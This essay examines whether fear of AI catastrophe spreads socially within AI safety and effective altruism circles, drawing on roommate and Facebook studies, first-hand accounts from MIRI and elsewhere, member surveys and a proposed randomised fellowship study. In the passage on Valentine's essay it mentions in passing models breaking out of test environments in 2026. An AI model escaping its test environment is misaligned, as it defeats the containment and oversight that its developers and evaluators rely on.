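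Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used the weather to get round this problem. With data from millions of Facebook users, they showed that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. People don't choose friends by the day's rainfall in another city, and the friends weren't in the rain themselves, so neither the choice of friends nor shared weather could explain the effect. For each person the rain affected directly, it altered the posts of about one or two others. Fowler and Christakis were co-authors, so the study was partly a reply to their critics. It still measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt.

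Random assignment of roommates tests more directly whether moods spread. If a computer pairs students who have never met, anxious students are no more likely than calm ones to get an anxious roommate. Researchers can then check whether a student's later mood depends on how her roommate felt at the start. Choice of friends can't explain such a link, and neither can later events that upset both students, because those events couldn't have affected the roommate's starting mood.

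### Randomly assigned roommates

Eisenberg, Golberstein and colleagues used this method with American college students in *Social Contagion of Mental Health* (2013) and found much less contagion than the network studies had suggested. They found no significant contagion of mental health overall and no evidence that happiness spread. They found "modest evidence" that anxiety and depression spread, with small effects at most.

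Eisenberg and colleagues checked whether students had avoided unhappy roommates or hardly seen them, but neither explained the weak results. They also found that roommates whose mental health was similar at the start became closer friends. This tendency, called homophily, appeared even though the university had paired the roommates at random. In a study of freely chosen friends, it would have looked like contagion.

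In *Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Can Be Contagious*, Haeffel and Hames (2013) tested whether students pick up their roommate's way of thinking about bad moods and events. They followed 103 pairs of first-year students at a private university in the American Midwest, where a computer assigns rooms. The students answered questionnaires within a month of arriving, then three and six months later. One measured brooding, which means dwelling on a low mood and what it means, and another measured how far students explained bad events in hopeless or self-critical ways.

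Students picked up brooding from their roommates. For each additional point in a roommate's starting score, a student's own score was about 0.17 points higher after three months and 0.16 points higher after six, allowing for her own starting score, depressive symptoms and stressful events. Students whose roommates brooded little also came to brood less themselves. The effect was not large. A student's own starting score predicted her later score more than twice as strongly as her roommate's did, and the roommate's influence did not grow between the third month and the sixth.

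The other way of thinking did not reliably spread. Its coefficient was 0.01 at three months and 0.12 at six, and chance could explain both. Haeffel and Hames suggest that a habit, such as brooding instead of going out to play sport, is easier to pick up than a set of beliefs about why things go wrong. If they are right, a newcomer might learn from her housemates to lie awake thinking about AI without sharing their P(doom).

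A roommate's depressive symptoms did not spread either, but how much a roommate brooded at the start did predict a student's later symptoms. Students whose own brooding rose in the first three months had nearly twice as many depressive symptoms at six months as the rest. That comparison wasn't randomized, though, so a failed exam or a break-up could have caused both. Several of the study's main results were also only barely statistically significant. Together, the two roommate studies make it plausible that living with a worrier affects an ordinary student, but unlikely that the effect is dramatic.

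### A week on Facebook

In the largest experiment on emotional contagion, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the Facebook news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). For some users, Facebook hid a proportion of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a proportion of those that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. A program counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

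| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer per 10,000 words | 4 more per 10,000 words |
| Negative | 6 more per 10,000 words | 7 fewer per 10,000 words |

The sample was so large that chance is very unlikely to explain the main effects, but they were tiny, the largest being 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user shown fewer positive posts would have written less positively than a randomly chosen user from the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

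Word counts are also a crude measure of feeling. A user whose friends seem subdued may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Seeing fewer happy posts about holidays and babies is also very different from seeing a feed full of warnings about extinction. Someone who follows mainly AI safety researchers may see a stronger and much more uniform mood for years, so the experiment can't set an upper limit on the effect of such a feed. But it does make it hard to believe that slight changes in the tone of what people read have large effects within a week.

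The experiment caused an outcry because the users didn't know they were in it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He did not question the results.

### Group houses and shared offices

No study appears to have measured fear of AI among randomly assigned housemates. Any estimate for a Berkeley group house therefore has to start from studies of students in dormitories, and the differences between the two settings could make it too high or too low.

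The students began as strangers, and most had classmates, teammates and families who did not share their roommate's mood. A newcomer to a rationalist or AI safety community may have chosen her housemates because she admires them, and may also work and socialise with them. Someone who lives with a worried AI researcher but works in a hospital spends eight hours a day among people who are thinking about something else. If she works at an AI safety organisation, her colleagues may be as worried as her housemates. Fowler and Christakis found that happiness did not spread between co-workers, but that gives little reassurance about an office where co-workers are also friends and housemates.

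A person also can't easily leave a circle that provides her home, work and friends, because leaving may mean losing all three, whereas leaving an ordinary job or flat means losing only a salary or a deposit. If the people around her make her miserable, she may therefore stay longer than she would elsewhere.

On the other hand, adults in their late twenties may be harder to influence than 18-year-olds who have just left home. Haeffel and Hames chose first-year students because such a big change in surroundings should make any contagion easier to detect. Those students seem more like a newcomer who has just moved to California than someone who has lived there for five years. Close friends also know one another's temperaments, and may discount the fears of a friend who panics about everything. Low brooding spread too, so a calm housemate may do some good. Whether a group house makes a newcomer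 more distressed should depend largely on who lives there.

A fellowship that houses its participants could test this cheaply by asking fellows for their P(doom) and level of anxiety before they arrive, assigning rooms at random, and asking again three months later. If the influence were about as strong as that of brooding (a correlation of 0.17), the organisers would need roughly 270 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from a single cohort of 50 would therefore be only weak evidence against such an influence.

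### Pensions and tinned soup

People also infer danger from what others do. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), Tobes, a member of London's effective altruism community, describes a party in the summer of 2022. An alignment researcher in the kitchen was cheerfully explaining a plan to use a small, well-understood AI to check a superintelligent one. Later the researcher mentioned that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they doubted they would need it. Over the next few weeks, Tobes wondered whether to pay less into his own.

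Mimicry can't explain this, because the researcher was upbeat and copying that mood would have cheered Tobes up. A fact about other people's behaviour stayed with him. People may state a P(doom) at a party partly for show, but someone who gives up tax relief and an employer's contributions seems to mean it.

Even so, the colleagues' decision to stop saving for retirement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows that they are sincere but not whether they are right. If three of them stopped because a fourth did, the listener has learned about only one person's judgement. The decision also suggests more certainty than the colleagues may feel. Most people who put the chance of doom before retirement at 20% would still save for the other 80%. The colleagues may have had much higher estimates, but they may also have expected AI to make everybody rich, or just needed the money for rent.

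People also take cues from others' calm, which can be badly misplaced. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In late January 2020, an accomplished government economist assured colleagues in a pub that the new virus in China was mostly media hype, and Tobes felt a little reassured. A few weeks later, a housemate who spent a lot of time on rationality forums carried crates of tinned food up to his room while the others rolled their eyes. The housemate was right about the virus, which doesn't make the forums right about AI, but someone who remembers the episode might understandably take their warnings about AI seriously.

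By February 2023 Tobes was waking up most mornings with a vague sense of doom, and pictured killer drones over the rooftops of East London. He had been reading post after post about P(doom) and short timelines, and OpenAI was making rapid progress. He also points to the dark of winter, a general tendency towards anxious thoughts, and a project with no secure funding. When a friend asked for his P(doom) the next month, he said "maybe like 20%". He gives no earlier figure, so the essay shows his growing distress but not how far his estimate had moved.

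That June he organised an event on AI governance for about 70 people and asked them to stick notes on a graph as they came in, showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to end in catastrophe. Most notes clustered around a 25% chance of catastrophe and AGI in 20 years. The second-largest cluster was at about 75% and seven years. Tobes looked at the graph and felt a pang of fear, while the people who had placed the notes ate hummus and chatted eagerly. Again, learning what others believed frightened him even though the mood in the room was good.

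One reader of the essay described the opposite situation. Nobody the reader knew in real life was worried about AI, and they all planned as though their lives would go much as their parents' had. The reader found this hard to live with but often slipped into the same way of thinking. In the report's terms, this is attenuation, and it too came from other people's conduct rather than from an argument.

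### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

The best-known first-hand account of distress in these communities is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality.) She turned down a job at Google and worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She did some of her best research there, met many of her friends through it, and wrote that she didn't regret going there.

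In 2017, by her account, things became much more tense. A prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's leaders came to expect it sooner too. The organisation grew secretive, and managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor thought human-level AI was further off. She recalls a lot of effort to change her mind, and to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that to disagree about timelines she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. (She later added that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that way of arguing.)

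Her social life was also mostly inside the community. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in psychological self-improvement. People spent a lot of time "debugging", or helping each other find and fix mental problems, and she says that those with more status did it to those with less. She and others drifted away from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work mattered so much. She also came to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job.

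In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She writes that it involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months afterwards. During the episode she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She asks whether this was surprising, after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post about AI forecasting could do that.

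Much of the fear she describes was of doing harm herself, or of what people at MIRI might do to her if she criticised it. She resisted the short timelines and gives no sign that her P(doom) rose, so her account doesn't fit a simple story in which frightened colleagues make a newcomer afraid of AI. Psychologists call an obsessive fear of doing wrong scrupulosity. A community could produce a lot of it in conscientious people by telling them that everything depends on their actions, even if everyone in it were cheerful.

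The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disagreed in a reply. He thought the main influence on her had been a social circle, not MIRI. He said the circle taught people that ordinary institutions, including MIRI, were hopelessly corrupt, and that it encouraged psychedelic drugs and discouraged psychiatric treatment. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this and that he was biased as a psychiatrist. He later spoke to the man he had placed at the centre of the circle, who disputed the account, and added an update saying that the man may not have been a central member. They were still trying to work out what had happened.

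Taylor answered that Alexander was crediting one person with an extraordinary power over other minds, based on occasional conversations. If people have no great hidden influence over one another, she argued, then several people around someone affect her, generally the closest ones most, and the accusation against that one person has no merit. If the influence is large, it deserves serious study. She was still very unsure how strong it is. The roommate studies fit the first possibility better. Alexander conceded that his position was somewhat inconsistent. Another commenter proposed a cause other than contagious fear. If someone's sense of being a good person rests on working on alignment, a persuasive argument that the work is a sham could be devastating.

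A former colleague who had worked at MIRI in the same period agreed with much of her account. The colleague thought that people in and around MIRI and CFAR had major mental health problems more often than the general population, and saw scrupulosity about AI safety as a common factor. The colleague also confirmed that the leaders had come to expect AI sooner and had repeatedly tried to persuade the staff to expect it sooner too, but regarded this as honest, since people who believe time is short will want their team to take the idea seriously. The colleague did not remember being forbidden to know what others were working on, and had kept up with people outside work, including family and a group of social dancers.

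Others objected that nobody had compared these organisations with start-ups, small charities or graduate schools, where plenty of people also become ill.

Two people who disagree about MIRI's merits both describe the shift in timelines and the pressure to accept it, so those events very probably happened. The extent of the secrecy is less certain. No number of witnesses could settle what made Taylor ill. By her own account she was under pressure at work, losing sleep, increasingly isolated and taking psychedelics, all within about a year. Two people held similar jobs in the same small organisation, but one kept a life outside it, including the dancers, while the other largely didn't. Outside friends may protect people, but someone who is already becoming unwell may also find it harder to keep up with friends.

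### Bloomberg's reporting

In March 2023 Ellen Huet reported on the Bay Area scene for Bloomberg Businessweek. One former rationalist told her that once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out of his doctoral programme, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who weren't devoting themselves to the problem. He thought that people who believe they are helping to prevent the end of the world are easy to manipulate. In his account the belief came first, and losing those friends afterwards would have left him with fewer people around him who thought differently.

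In much of Huet's article, women described sexual harassment and abuse in the community and said that others had excused it or played it down. A woman whose harasser is also her housemate's friend and her employer's funder has good reason to be anxious, whatever she thinks about AI. Researchers who asked only about her mood and her P(doom) could easily attribute her anxiety to fear of AI.

Reporters tend to hear from unhappy former members, while someone who is content in a group house has little reason to call a journalist. Press accounts can also understate the problem. Taylor kept quiet for years because she was afraid of how people would react, and she believes many others with similar symptoms have never spoken publicly.

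## How common distress is, and whether the community adds to it or relieves it

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed the mental health of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), animal welfare and similar causes. He described the results to Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to spend their careers on large global problems. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

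### The 2026 survey

| Problem | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent picked six problems from a list. About half (52%) said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

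Little of this distress is clearly fear of AI. A grant deadline can keep someone from relaxing, and imposter syndrome is a worry about one's own ability. The item closest to fear of an AI catastrophe is fear of death, which only about 9% of respondents raised when describing their difficulties in their own words.

The percentages are rough. Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80 people, and even if Greenberg had picked them at random, the 54% for anxiety would have a margin of error of 11 points either way. They chose whether to answer, and people who find the work hard have more reason to do so, but the survey probably missed anyone who had already quit because of the strain. The results mix people who worry about AI with people who worry about factory farms. Greenberg reported no comparison group and nothing about how much time respondents spent with others in the field. A couple of respondents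 objected that one question had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health.

An older survey, the EA Survey 2022, did let respondents report improvement. Most of the effective altruists who answered said that their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, reports this result. The team asked the researcher David Moss to compare groups, and he found no significant difference between more and less engaged members, or between people focused on the long-term future and people focused on present problems. If closeness to the community or thinking about extinction did great harm, the more engaged members or the people focused on the long-term future should have reported worse effects.

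The team acknowledges that people who had left because they were miserable would not have answered the survey. One reader pointed out that if many unhappy people left after a couple of years, the long-standing members who remained should look the most satisfied. But newer members reported slightly larger improvements than long-standing ones. The survey also predates most of the recent alarm about AI, so its results may be out of date.

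Danica Willbanks's earlier survey of 303 effective altruists found that 45% had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* compares this with national rates of no more than about 25%, and concludes that people with disorders were more likely either to join the movement or to answer the survey. More involved respondents tended to have slightly better mental health, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, about 44% of those who often attended meetings had a diagnosis, compared with 52% of those who never did.

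### Frightening work or an ordinary career

The simplest explanation for the strain is that the subject is frightening. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that some clients live in a constant low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. Someone who thinks everyone may die soon can feel this way even if the people around them aren't afraid.

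Disturbing material can wear people down in related jobs too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) discusses red-teamers, who look for weaknesses in AI models by posing as people with bad intentions. They may spend their days trying to get a model to explain how to build a bomb or end one's life, and the work can feel endless. The paper compares them to therapists, who can become exhausted by hearing about similar suffering again and again. This makes it plausible that disturbing material also wears down alignment researchers, though they may spend the day reading code rather than the vivid descriptions of harm that red-teamers read.

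If the prospect of AI catastrophe is frightening in itself, it should also frighten people outside the community, and to some extent it does. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reported that more people were bringing worries about AI to therapy, though those worries may not have been about extinction.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that AI safety may have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects, and that its members may prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their work. The commenter used GPT to find figures for early-career academics. In a survey of 6,320 PhD students by the journal *Nature*, 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns. Of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like imposters. In another *Nature* survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers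 had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered leaving or cutting back.

These questions differ too much for their figures to be compared directly. A student can rank work–life balance as a top concern and still stop thinking about work every evening. Clinical symptoms are probably the best basis for comparison. A meta-analysis covering 15,626 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%. Greenberg reported that "very few" of his respondents were likely to have a disorder, but gave no percentage. Unless the questionnaires differed a lot, his respondents seem to have been in better mental health than the students.

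Another commenter replied that early-career academia is a poor benchmark because it is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if people there are just as anxious and lonely, something else must be harming them, perhaps the prospect of catastrophe.

In response, zsolt kelly bene argued that AI safety jobs are often insecure too. Of all past participants in the MATS mentoring programme, 63% applied for funding to continue as independent researchers as soon as they finished. About three quarters of fellows now go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has followed only one cohort beyond the extension, and about 17% of its 18 members were unemployed five months later. Even so, kelly bene thought that existential risk might contribute a good deal to people's distress, but did not think the resemblance to academia was evidence of this.

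This reading of the figures seems right to me, and comparing people within AI safety would be more informative than comparing fields. If insecure careers cause most of the strain, researchers with permanent jobs should feel much better than those on three-month fellowships, even if both groups think catastrophe is equally likely.

### Admiration for overwork, and contagious fear

Greenberg suggested that the desire for admiration can also cause strain. In a community that values doing good, people may come to believe that the hardest workers are admired most, and push themselves past the point where anyone still admires it. Rodriguez had thought she worked hard purely to have an impact, but on reflection she recognised that she also wanted other people, including her manager, to think well of her. Since the world's problems never run out, there is no obvious place to stop. One respondent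 wrote that the feeling of having done enough for the day "almost never arrives".

This is social influence, but it spreads a standard of effort and can do so without changing anyone's fear of AI. It could explain the four most common problems in the survey (trouble switching off, imposter syndrome, burnout and guilt) equally well among people whose P(doom) is 2% and those whose P(doom) is 50%.

Emotional contagion is the hardest explanation to check with a survey like Greenberg's. Jacob Coxon told the BBC that staff still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If he is right, they may have frightened one another, or what they saw at work may have alarmed them all.

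Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, argued that the community's talk about AI has an emotional pattern of its own. A friend of Valentine's compared it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. If that is right, a newcomer in any year could hear alarm that seems to be mounting, whether or not the danger had grown. Valentine proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like mid-2025. Some of the alarm since the essay has followed new events that a loop of talk can't explain, such as models breaking out of test environments in 2026. The roommate experiments also suggest that any contagion between housemates is modest.

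### Alone with the problem

Having friends who don't worry about AI can be hard too. Rodriguez's therapists said that some clients feel cut off because friends and relatives think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. A coach who works with people in AI safety wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that friends often don't know enough to understand what is upsetting the client. Either the client spends 20 minutes explaining alignment, or the friend skips straight to reassurance. *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) described the same problem in therapy, where researchers spend their first few sessions explaining their job. Ramaiz is a clinician who is setting up free training for other therapists.

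A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety describes some typical difficulties through disguised cases. "Bella" becomes more anxious when her therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. "Chang" lives far from any AI safety hub and has nobody nearby to discuss the subject with. When he brings it up at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are mildly curious, and he concludes that they don't get it.

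Coaches and therapists meet only people who want help, and some of them charge for it. The coach on the forum acknowledged a professional interest in the subject and perhaps a biased sample. Isolation may also be a symptom of distress. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) wrote about neglecting mental health problems while trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, but had been prone to depressive feelings for many years.

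A listener may not need to share the worry, or even understand it, to help. *2021 EA mental health survey results* includes the view that professionals who listen and try to understand seem adequate for diagnosis and therapy, even if they know little about effective altruism. Greenberg thinks friends can also help if the conversation is about how the work feels and not about whether AI is dangerous. Rodriguez doubted this would work with some of her own friends and family, who she guessed would think she was "kind of insane".

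The Centre for Effective Altruism's team writes that community engagement and a sense of purpose are typically good for mental health. Friends can give practical help, and psychologists who study social support describe a "buffering" effect, in which stress does less harm to people who believe others would help them. AI safety groups also offer a way to act on the fear. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because doing something small was easier to bear than passive dread. That relief might come from the work, the colleagues or both.

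### Less lonely and more worried

Company can ease one feeling while strengthening another. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that the community organiser Dony Christie held in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. About two dozen people came, and some sat in a circle on a blanket, eating cookies and arguing about how to prevent the collapse of civilisation. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents, called safety an engineering problem, while the protest organiser Elliot Callender wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development.

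But everyone the reporter spoke to felt an urgent need to act. Gunasekaran was questioning her plans for a PhD. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Callender said that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a tiny risk if he has little time left. A lonely newcomer could make friends at such an afternoon but also leave with a stronger sense that the danger is real, as Tobes did after he heard about the pensions.

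Suppose that over the next few months her loneliness falls from 60 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, while her worry about AI rises from 40 to 55. If asked whether the community has been good for her mental health, she may well sincerely say yes. Her answer would count as favourable in the EA Survey, even though her worry about AI had grown. Schoolchildren who co-ruminated showed a similar mixture of benefit and harm.

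Having company doesn't always relieve loneliness, either. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients can no longer relate to close friends who disagree with them about, for instance, taking a safety job at a company like OpenAI. Such disagreements are hard to set aside when each friend thinks the other may be helping to end the world.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A residential fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose at random who moves in, as well as who shares a room. The organisers would draw lots among applicants willing to accept any of three outcomes. One group would live and work together, a second would follow the same programme from home, with the same reading, mentors and pay, and a third would wait six months for the next round. The second group would show roughly how the residents would have fared if they had not lived and worked together.

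Everyone would answer the same questions before the draw and again after three months. The first round would come before the draw because news about a place could affect people's mood. The researchers would ask about P(doom), worry over AI, loneliness, guilt, general anxiety and depression, and record working hours, job prospects and time spent with people who worry about AI. Measuring people repeatedly is feasible, because Rethink Wellbeing, a mental health organisation for effective altruists, already reports changes in symptoms among participants in its group programme.

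In a hypothetical example, all three groups start with an average worry score of 40. After three months, the people waiting are at 45, those at home at 48 and the residents at 52. The news and other outside events would account for about 5 points of the residents' 12-point rise, the programme for 3, and living together for 4. Without the waiting group, the researchers might attribute all 12 points to the fellowship. Having that group is especially important now, because Marketplace reported in October 2026 that fears of losing control of AI had recently burst into the national conversation.

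The 4 points could still come from contagious fear, pressure to overwork or arguments that residents heard over dinner. The other measurements would help to tell these apart:

| Explanation | What the researchers should see |
|---|---|
| The subject is frightening | Worry rises about equally among residents and people at home |
| Careers are insecure | Strain rises as funding runs out, and falls when someone gets a stable job |
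| Overwork brings status | Residents work longer hours and feel guiltier, but need not worry more about AI |
| Fear is contagious | Worry rises most among residents whose randomly assigned roommates were worried at the start |
| Company gives relief | Residents become less lonely than people at home |

Several rows could be true at once. To test the fourth row, the researchers would also have to check whether worried roommates simply knew more arguments, perhaps by asking residents which arguments they had heard and from whom.

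The study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between residents and people at home, so several fellowships would have to pool their results. By one projection, AI safety programmes are offering 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, which would be more than enough.

Three months may also be too short. Rodriguez remembers feeling a high when she first came to believe in existential risks, because she had learned something important and had a chance to help. The therapists she interviewed recognized this pattern and said that chronic stress and burnout tend to appear later. Researchers who stopped after one summer might record only the early excitement, so they should follow both the residents and the people at home for at least two years, including anyone who leaves the field.

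## Selection, evidence or social influence

No one has yet run a randomised study like that, so explanations of the high estimates in these communities have to rely on surveys, forecasting projects and personal accounts. Nearly all of these concern people's estimates of the risk, not their distress.

The leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers from across the field answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, with a median of 5%. The means are closer, at 34% and 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high answers. The comparison is rough because the leaders counted every cause of extinction, while the researchers counted only AI but had no deadline. AI also improved a great deal between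 the two surveys.

### How an average can rise when nobody changes her mind

Suppose 100 students finish an introductory course on AI risk. Half of them put P(doom) at 2%, 30 put it at 10% and 20 put it at 50%. The more worried a student is, the more likely she is to join the local group, and the more likely a member is to write about the subject. (All the numbers are invented.)

| P(doom) | Finished the course | Joined the group | Write posts |
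|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Mean | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| Median | 6% | 50% | 50% |

The mean triples from the first column to the last, and the median rises even more, though no student has changed her estimate. A newcomer who judges informed opinion by what people write will think it far gloomier than it is. If she then raises her own estimate to match, selection among the writers has led to social influence on her.

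Real figures suggest that selection could be this powerful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Half gave 5% or less, and the next tenth gave at most 10%. Those 60% contribute at most 3.5 points to the overall mean of 16.2% (0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 10). The worried 40% must contribute at least the other 12.7 points, so their own mean is at least 12.7 ÷ 0.4, or about 32%.

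That is close to the leaders' mean of 34%. A field that recruited only from this worried minority could therefore start out almost as pessimistic as the leaders are now, before its members had influenced one another. The calculation shows only that selection could be enough to explain the leaders' pessimism. Many of the leaders never worked as AI researchers, and the 2023 survey used several questions about extinction, which may have drawn different answers.

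### Who writes the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks selection affects arguments as well as people. He was trying to explain why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy, even though he couldn't refute every argument for them.

He argues that a small group of clever people has spent years building the case that AI will be catastrophic, and that no comparable group has spent as long on the case against. People who think the idea is nonsense when they first hear it usually move on to other things, so their objections stay undeveloped while the other side keeps improving its replies. A fair-minded newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find the worried side's arguments better, whether or not AI is dangerous.

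A fellow member of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, made the comparison with Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists, who can rebut the common objections to their views and may sincerely believe that their opponents have no answer. The forecaster worried most about which kinds of people lose interest. Neuroscientists may doubt that larger models will be enough, engineers may find progress slow, and policy specialists may expect society to cope. Some enthusiasts told Sempere that they have to win sceptics over one at a time because each has a different objection. He pointed out that the objections together can outweigh a case that holds up against each one separately.

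The same imbalance in arguments also exists where the majority is right. Sempere recalled that defenders of evolution once had much better collections of arguments than creationists did, because they were correct. So a lopsided debate is a reason to trust one's impression of the arguments less, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. Sempere still put the chance of doom at around 10%.

One critic replied that the argument has weakened with time, because people on both sides have discussed AI risk for so long that a newcomer can read the main objections for herself. A tenfold difference in effort between the sides matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less by the thousandth. This seems right about objections that any intelligent reader can think of, but it is less convincing about those that need a career in neuroscience, because the people best able to develop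 them are among those who left.

### Newcomers who were not persuaded

Some people hear the case for AI risk, doubt it and stay anyway. Katja Grace, who now surveys AI researchers about the risk, recalled in her talk *Will AI end everything?* that she met Anna Salamon, later a co-founder of CFAR, on her first day in America in 2008. Salamon urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced but said she would think about it, and she was still thinking about it 15 years later. She evidently stayed out of interest rather than agreement.

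A data scientist in Finland joined her university's revived effective altruism group soon after she started work as an AI developer in 2018. She liked the group but thought its worries about AI were odd. For years she avoided the question, telling herself first that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to help, and then that other risks mattered more. Eventually she read two of the best-known books on the subject and took a course in AI safety. In 2022 she still had no settled opinion, and noticed that she was afraid of concluding that the risk didn't matter.

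She also wrote that she might have decided effective altruism wasn't for her if she had known at the beginning how seriously its leading figures took AI risk. If she had left, surveys of the movement would have lost a sceptic with professional experience of AI, and the movement's average level of worry would have risen slightly.

The president of Columbia University's effective altruism group was persuaded more quickly. Three months after he got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. He knew he shouldn't change his mind too much after each conversation, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home convinced. After several months and some reading of the movement's critics, he decided he had been "duped", and he later resigned. He still thought AI safety might be the most important problem, but he no longer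 trusted how he had come to believe it.

As an organiser, he had also selected people himself. At the end of an introductory course, he asked the five participants what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He pushed the last two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the others. A survey of the group's active members a year later might have found that they all cared about AI, although nobody had persuaded anyone.

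One retreat changed his mind for a few months, but after running another for newcomers from four universities, he felt that he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously. He suspected that he overestimated organisers' influence, and that most people who become deeply involved already saw the world in much the same way.

### Surveys of members

Selection can explain why members differ from outsiders, but not why someone who stays changes their mind. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of the effective altruists surveyed had changed their main cause since joining, and that 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That is about 23% of all respondents (0.42 × 0.54). People who moved away from these causes and then left the movement would not have answered, so the survey probably missed some of these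 changes.

More involved members also give AI a higher priority. In the 2022 edition, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause (one that mainly concerns the long-term future), compared with 26% of less engaged respondents. Only 13% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority solely to a cause that helps people or animals now, compared with 31% of less engaged respondents.

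Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses to the next edition in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. They controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year each person got involved, and engagement was still the strongest predictor of people's priorities. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 38.9%, compared with 29.7% among the rest. The number of years someone had been involved made no substantial difference.

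If time in the movement alone made people more worried about AI, the number of years should matter. But the result doesn't rule out social influence, since someone can go to one meeting a year for a decade or move into a group house within a month. It also doesn't show that engagement changes people's priorities, because someone who becomes alarmed about AI has a good reason to attend more events.

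These surveys also asked about priorities rather than probabilities. A member who begins to care about people living a thousand years from now may make AI her top priority without changing her estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

LessWrong's annual census comes closer to what is needed, because respondents estimate the probability of a global catastrophe. About 31% of the roughly 540 respondents in one recent year had also answered an earlier census, and the organiser keeps an optional code that can link one person's answers across years. Comparing the same members' answers over time would remove much of the effect of who joins. It would still miss people who left, and couldn't separate the influence of the forum from that of the news.

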